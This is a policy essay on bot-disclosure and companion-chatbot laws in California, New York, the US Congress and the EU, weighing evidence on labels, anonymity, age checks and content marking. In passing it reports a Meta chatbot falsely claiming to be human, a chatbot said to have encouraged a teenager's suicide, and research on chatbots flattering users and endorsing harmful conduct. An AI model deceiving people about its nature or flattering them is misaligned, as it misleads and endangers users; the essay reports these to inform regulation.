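In 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson tried to turn SB 1001 into something close to a general disclosure rule. Her bill, AB 410, dropped the requirements that a bot deceive people and that it seek to influence a sale or vote. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the bill would have required every bot to identify itself before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked what it was, and not mislead people about it.

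The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had opposed the first version of SB 1001, objected that a rule for all chatbots served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The committee called both points debatable. It thought people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine in virtually any setting where a bot could pass for a person. This single justification would answer Lamo and Calo's complaint that a blanket rule would need a different one for each use of a bot, though it is unclear whether a court would accept an interest that general. The committee's discussion of the First Amendment cites Salib and Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, but not "Regulating Bot Speech".

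Amendments then limited the bill to bots that operate autonomously and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, so as to exclude cartoon characters in video games. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) covered only accounts and applications whose output came substantially from generative AI. It would have covered an art account run by a language model if the account communicated with people, but it might not have covered an older art bot that only filled in templates.

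Legislators gave little weight to the free speech objection. Microsoft supported AB 410, and the Senate committee knew of no opposition by July. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records votes of 77 to 2 in the Assembly and 13 to 0 in the Senate committee. The bill then went to the Senate's suspense file, and its last recorded action, on August 29, 2025, was "Held under submission". LegiScan gives no reason, so the outcome isn't evidence that Lamo and Calo's side prevailed. The June 2026 analysis of AB 1609 still described SB 1001 in its original terms.

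AB 410 would also have given public prosecutors an express power to sue and set a penalty of $1,000 per violation, both of which SB 1001 lacked. There is little sign that anyone has enforced SB 1001 without these provisions. The two committee analyses of AB 410 and the Senate's analysis of AB 1609 mention no cases under it, although committees proposing to strengthen a law usually have reason to discuss how it has fared. There may still have been cases, since someone could have relied on the statute in a claim under California's unfair competition law, as Stricke suggested. DLA Piper identifies a likely obstacle to enforcement: the intent SB 1001 requires is often hard to prove. Such narrow requirements can help protect a law from constitutional challenge, partly because the law then rarely applies.

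### What happens when people are told

The best-known evidence on sales is now rather old. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues reported a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent, and customers thought it knew less and had less empathy.

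The bot started these calls, so they are close to what Lamo and Calo had in mind. They support the article's view that commerce is the easy case for a label, because knowing about the bot clearly affected what people bought. The drop in purchases also explains why a seller might not volunteer that information. It is less clear that disclosure left customers better off. Some may have avoided a pushy machine, while others may have turned down a suitable offer out of prejudice. The effect was weaker when disclosure came later in the call and among customers with experience of AI. Many more people have that experience now, so I wouldn't expect a drop close to 80 percent today.

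In political persuasion, however, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it.

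Esther Boissin and colleagues found a similar result in a 2025 experiment, in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. The researchers told some participants that the model was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell in both groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

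Together, the two studies weaken the case for election labels as a defence against persuasion, though neither tested a hostile campaign on social media and their null results don't rule out a modest effect elsewhere. Lamo and Calo had doubted such labels for another reason, that bots do much of their damage by acting in large numbers. Neither study tested that argument, since no participant saw a trending list or an inflated follower count. But the results suggest that a label may not do much even when one reader sees one message. Voters may still want to know who or what is speaking, whether or not the answer changes their vote.

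Labels can also fail when the chatbot contradicts them. The Senate committee's analysis of AB 410 quoted a WIRED test of Meta's celebrity chatbots, which carried the notice "Messages are generated by AI". When reporters asked a character called Max whether he was an AI, he said he was "the real deal" and a private chef. Utah's duty to answer truthfully and Washington's ban on claims to be human address this problem better than a notice at the top of the screen.

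### Reminders and emotional dependence

Supporters of reminders for companion users see a different purpose for disclosure. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told the Senate committee that AB 410's notice would "interrupt the immersion" of talking to a bot. This is plausible, and the notice could have that effect even on users who already know they are talking to a bot.

In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know it isn't human, and that knowing this doesn't prevent attachment. It may even encourage attachment, because people confide in a machine that they expect not to judge them. For someone who is already isolated, regular messages that the companion isn't human could remind them that they have nobody else, and could make their distress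 worse. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo draw on related research and did not test the three-hour notice, so their argument gives legislatures more reason to test reminders than to abolish them.

In an earlier study led by Laestadius, researchers analysed 582 Reddit posts about mental health, written between 2017 and 2021 by users of Replika, a companion app. Some users had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and felt that it had needs they had to look after. Reddit posts can't show how common this was, but they do show that people can know they are talking to software and still feel responsible for it.

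"Regulating Bot Speech" didn't anticipate emotional dependence on chatbots. In most of the cases Lamo and Calo discussed, the bot approaches the victim or pretends to be something else, but users can become dependent on a chatbot that does neither. Their advice to match the remedy to the harm still helps, because it shows why a label is an awkward remedy for dependence. Legislatures seem to partly agree, since all twelve companion chatbot laws also require a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. From July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots in California will have to limit that use by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change the setting.

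## Anonymity, identity checks and the labelling of machine speech

The way officials enforce a disclosure rule can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Lamo and Calo illustrated this with an imaginary Twitter account that posts eccentric criticism of local politicians (p. 1023). One politician, who is up for re-election, notices that the account keeps answering his followers with variations on the same complaint about his record. He suspects a bot and asks the local prosecutor to enforce a law requiring election bots to identify themselves.

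### The accused account

A prosecutor trying to find out whether an anonymous critic's account is a bot covered by California's SB 1001 would start with its public posts. These would tell her little, since both bots and people with a grievance repeat themselves. Chatting with the account would no longer help, because a current language model can pass for a person, and Lamo and Calo also foresaw bots that would call in a human helper when challenged. She would therefore need the platform's records, such as an email address or telephone number. Those would reveal the critic's identity to her, but she still wouldn't know whether SB 1001 applies.

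The critic could ask a court to block the demand. In defamation cases, many American courts use some version of a New Jersey test called *Dendrite*. The plaintiff must notify the anonymous speaker, identify the offending statements and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm to each side. A prosecutor would struggle to meet a similar test under SB 1001, because the law depends on what the operator intended, and she can hardly prove that before she knows who the operator is. Anonymous speakers have less protection from a grand jury. Lamo and Calo cite a federal appeals court ruling that let a grand jury investigating fraud unmask people who had reviewed their employer on Glassdoor.

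Prosecutors have little reason to go to this trouble under SB 1001, which has no penalty of its own. California's unfair competition law, the most likely substitute, covers business practices, and a lone critic's posts may not count as one. The risk of prosecution is probably low, but a politician who mainly wants the critic's name doesn't need a conviction to get it.

A law that binds a chatbot's operator, such as California's companion chatbot law, avoids most of the risk to anonymity. An investigator can open the app, talk to the chatbot and see whether the required notice appears, without learning any user's name.

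However, such a law would not help the politician. If the critic had a companion chatbot write the replies and pasted them into Twitter, the chatbot's operator would have to notify only the critic, who already knows a chatbot wrote them. Nobody would have to notify the voters. The critic would stay anonymous because the law doesn't regulate the Twitter account.

### The European reply

The EU AI Act also puts the main duty on the company that supplies the system. For this reason, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the 2021 draft "somewhat resolves" Lamo and Calo's unmasking objection. The authorities that enforce the Act look for faulty products on the market, so they can pursue a bot's seller without identifying its user. They can compel online intermediaries to help, but only those that facilitate the product's sale, and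 it was unclear whether these included the social network where the bot was posting.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius said "somewhat" because provider, user and speaker can be hard to tell apart. Their example was someone who uses GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, to write 280-character posts for Twitter. If OpenAI is the provider, it is unclear what it should do. It could end every output with "#bot", which would be absurd for most other uses of the model, or it could try to train the 175-billion-parameter model to disclose that it is a bot. The draft assumed that a vendor would assemble a chatbot and resell it, but people could already configure general models for themselves. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested that the law might have to drop the distinction between provider and user and recognise hybrids of the two.

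The final Act kept the distinction, calling users "deployers", and added a requirement in Article 50(2) that providers mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. This is better than a hashtag, but a mark in a file's metadata is lost when someone copies the words into a post, and a statistical watermark is hard to detect in a text that short.

The critic's own duties under the final Act depend on facts that nobody can see from the posts:

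- Someone who uses a ready-made chatbot for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer.
- A paid campaign worker who posts the same replies is probably a deployer. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.
- A hobbyist who connects a general model to an account, so that it replies by itself, might count as a provider. The exemption for personal use covers only deployers.

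To tell which description fits, an authority would have to find out who runs the account. The exception for reviewed text doesn't fully solve this problem, since an anonymous writer who relies on it may have to show who is editorially responsible.

The same difficulty arises with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of existing people, places or events. The 2021 draft required professional users to disclose them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that market authorities had the power to unmask those users or the forensic skill to investigate them. They also thought the duty was too broad, since it might cover a business that generated a bland picture of a boardroom for its marketing.

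Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The draft exempted deepfakes where necessary for free expression or the arts, while the final text requires some disclosure even for evidently artistic or satirical work. The disclosure must not spoil the work, which at least avoids the screen-filling label at issue in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The unmasking objection therefore has much less force against Article 50(1) than against SB 1001, but it applies again to Article 50(4).

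### Age checks

Lamo and Calo were concerned about people who speak anonymously in public. Legislatures have since created a different problem by requiring chatbot companies to check their users' ages, which can expose people who want to read, ask questions or confide in a chatbot privately.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), or S9051B, became law on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars companies from offering minors twelve kinds of feature. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or bring up personal matters the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. Although its title refers to companion features, the law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for tools limited to purposes such as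 customer service.

A company must check that a user is an adult before offering these features, and the user's word isn't enough. A company that removes the features for everyone doesn't have to check ages. Until the state attorney general issues rules, companies that check ages must offer more than one method. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the company. Because either is enough, a company could offer a passport check and a bank check, with no anonymous option. It must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

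Under California's SB 1119, companion chatbot operators can either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that most checks on apps will rely on a signal from the phone or computer. The operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then tells the app whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult, without revealing the user's name.

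If browsers don't supply such a signal, operators would have to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would accept facial analysis, government identification or a cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own statement.

The alternative of protecting everyone helps anonymity less than it seems to. Under the final text of SB 1119, as posted on GovBuddy, an operator can't lift the default time limits or switch on the chatbot's long-term memory unless it knows the user is an adult. Adults can stay anonymous, but they then have to use a chatbot set up for a child.

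The federal GUARD Act would go further by banning AI companions for minors altogether. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the bill would require everyone to verify their age before using an AI companion, with continuing verification afterwards. In November, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators still hoped to use the annual defence policy bill to pass online safety measures.

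The EFF acknowledges that an amendment narrowed the GUARD Act from nearly every chatbot to those that simulate emotional or personal relationships. It objects that the permitted checks still depend on a person's real identity, for example through financial records or an age-verified app store account. Millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank, and others may give up a service to avoid the check. The EFF also thinks that fines of up to $250,000 per violation would lead small developers to shut out younger users entirely.

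Supporters of age checks have a serious case. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B, she shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that he had told the chatbot, but not his parents, about his intentions, and that Hochul said it had encouraged him. Many earlier laws protected minors only when the company knew, or had reason to know, their age. This gives companies some incentive not to ask, which a duty to check removes.

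Some of the evidence for these laws also applies to adults. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysing an earlier version of SB 1119, cited a Stanford study of flattery by chatbots. AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's answers did, and a single flattering exchange made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. If flattery is bad for everyone, a legislature could restrict it for everyone without checking ages, but this would limit what adults may hear.

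Critics also object to the laws on practical grounds. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, describes age verification as ineffective and copied from social media regulation, and prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports the Business Council of New York State's argument that S9051B would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". This uncertainty could also affect anonymity, because a company unsure whether its chatbot flatters people may decide to check every user's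 age.

The Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. It applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the law only incidentally burdened adults while keeping minors from material they had no constitutional right to see. That reasoning is harder to apply to chatbot laws, because minors do have a right to hear opinions, and New York's list includes a chatbot's opinions.

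### Proving that someone is human

Lamo and Calo wanted people accused of being bots to have a way to prove they were human without revealing their identity. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed something close to this in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, would check that an applicant is a real person who has not already had a credential from that issuer, then put one on the applicant's phone. When a website requested proof, the phone would show cryptographically that its owner held a valid credential, without identifying the owner.

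The credential would give each website a different pseudonym for the same person. A site could stop someone from opening many accounts, but two sites couldn't match their records to trace that person, and the issuer couldn't see where anyone had used the credential. World, the iris-scanning project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is the best-known attempt to build something similar.

The critic in the example could use such a credential to show that a person held the account. That might persuade the prosecutor to stop, but it would not prove that the person wrote the posts, because people can lend their credentials to bots, as Adler and his co-authors recognised. The test under SB 1001 is whether a person was responsible for the posts. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, addresses part of this gap by proposing credentials that record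 who authorised an AI agent and what it may do. These would help to identify a bot but could also reveal its owner.

Personhood credentials are more promising against the harms from large numbers of bots that Lamo and Calo thought labels would miss. A seller of fake followers like Devumi could hardly stay in business if each account needed a different human's credential. But issuers would gain power over who can speak. If the issuer refused someone, or they didn't trust it, they could lose access to any site that required a credential, which is why Adler and his co-authors wanted several issuers.

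The main obstacle to using an anonymous proof of humanity as a defence is now legal as much as technical, because neither SB 1001 nor Article 50 requires an investigator to accept one. California's proposed age regulations would accept an anonymous cryptographic proof that someone is an adult, so a legislature could plausibly do the same for proof that someone is human.

### Content marks and platform filters

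Lamo and Calo also warned that once the law made machine speech easy to recognise, platforms and foreign governments could easily block it. The label proposed at the time was a notice on an account. Content marking instead attaches the signal to each picture, recording or text, so a platform's software can sort millions of items without anyone reading a notice.

Article 50(2) and (4) of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. EU negotiators had agreed in May to give generators already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. That duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

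California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, also began to apply on August 2, 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. It covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden marks in the images, video and audio they generate, but not in text. The marks identify the company and the system, and the company must offer a free tool for detecting them. The tool may not reveal personal information about the person who made the content, so the statute protects that person's anonymity better than SB 1001 protects the critic's. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms will have to check content for these marks and show users what they find.

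Platforms began to filter AI content before any of these duties applied. In December 2022, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT because too many were wrong. Deezer, a French music streaming service, began labelling AI-generated music in 2025 and excludes fully generated tracks from its recommendations. Pinterest added a setting that year that lets users see fewer AI images. In January 2026, Bandcamp, an online music shop, banned music made wholly or largely by AI.

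These companies acted because of spam, poor quality, fraud or their users' complaints, and Deezer built its own detector. Their actions confirm Lamo and Calo's prediction that people would want to filter machine-made content, but the mandates Lamo and Calo feared didn't prompt the filtering. Compulsory marks could still make filtering easier and more common, especially after California's platform duty starts. However, that duty only requires platforms to show the information, and they can still recommend marked content as much as they like.

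Sorting can also hurt human speakers. In 2024 Meta labelled real photographs "Made with AI" because editing software had left a marker in the files after minor retouching. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". That system was voluntary too, but a legal duty to display marks could spread the same mistake to many more platforms. A platform that demoted everything with a mark would also demote some human work.

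Lamo and Calo's warning about foreign governments has turned out differently from what they imagined, because a government that wants to suppress machine-written criticism can now order labels itself, without needing an American mandate. In September 2025, China introduced its own rules requiring visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content and requiring platforms to check for them.
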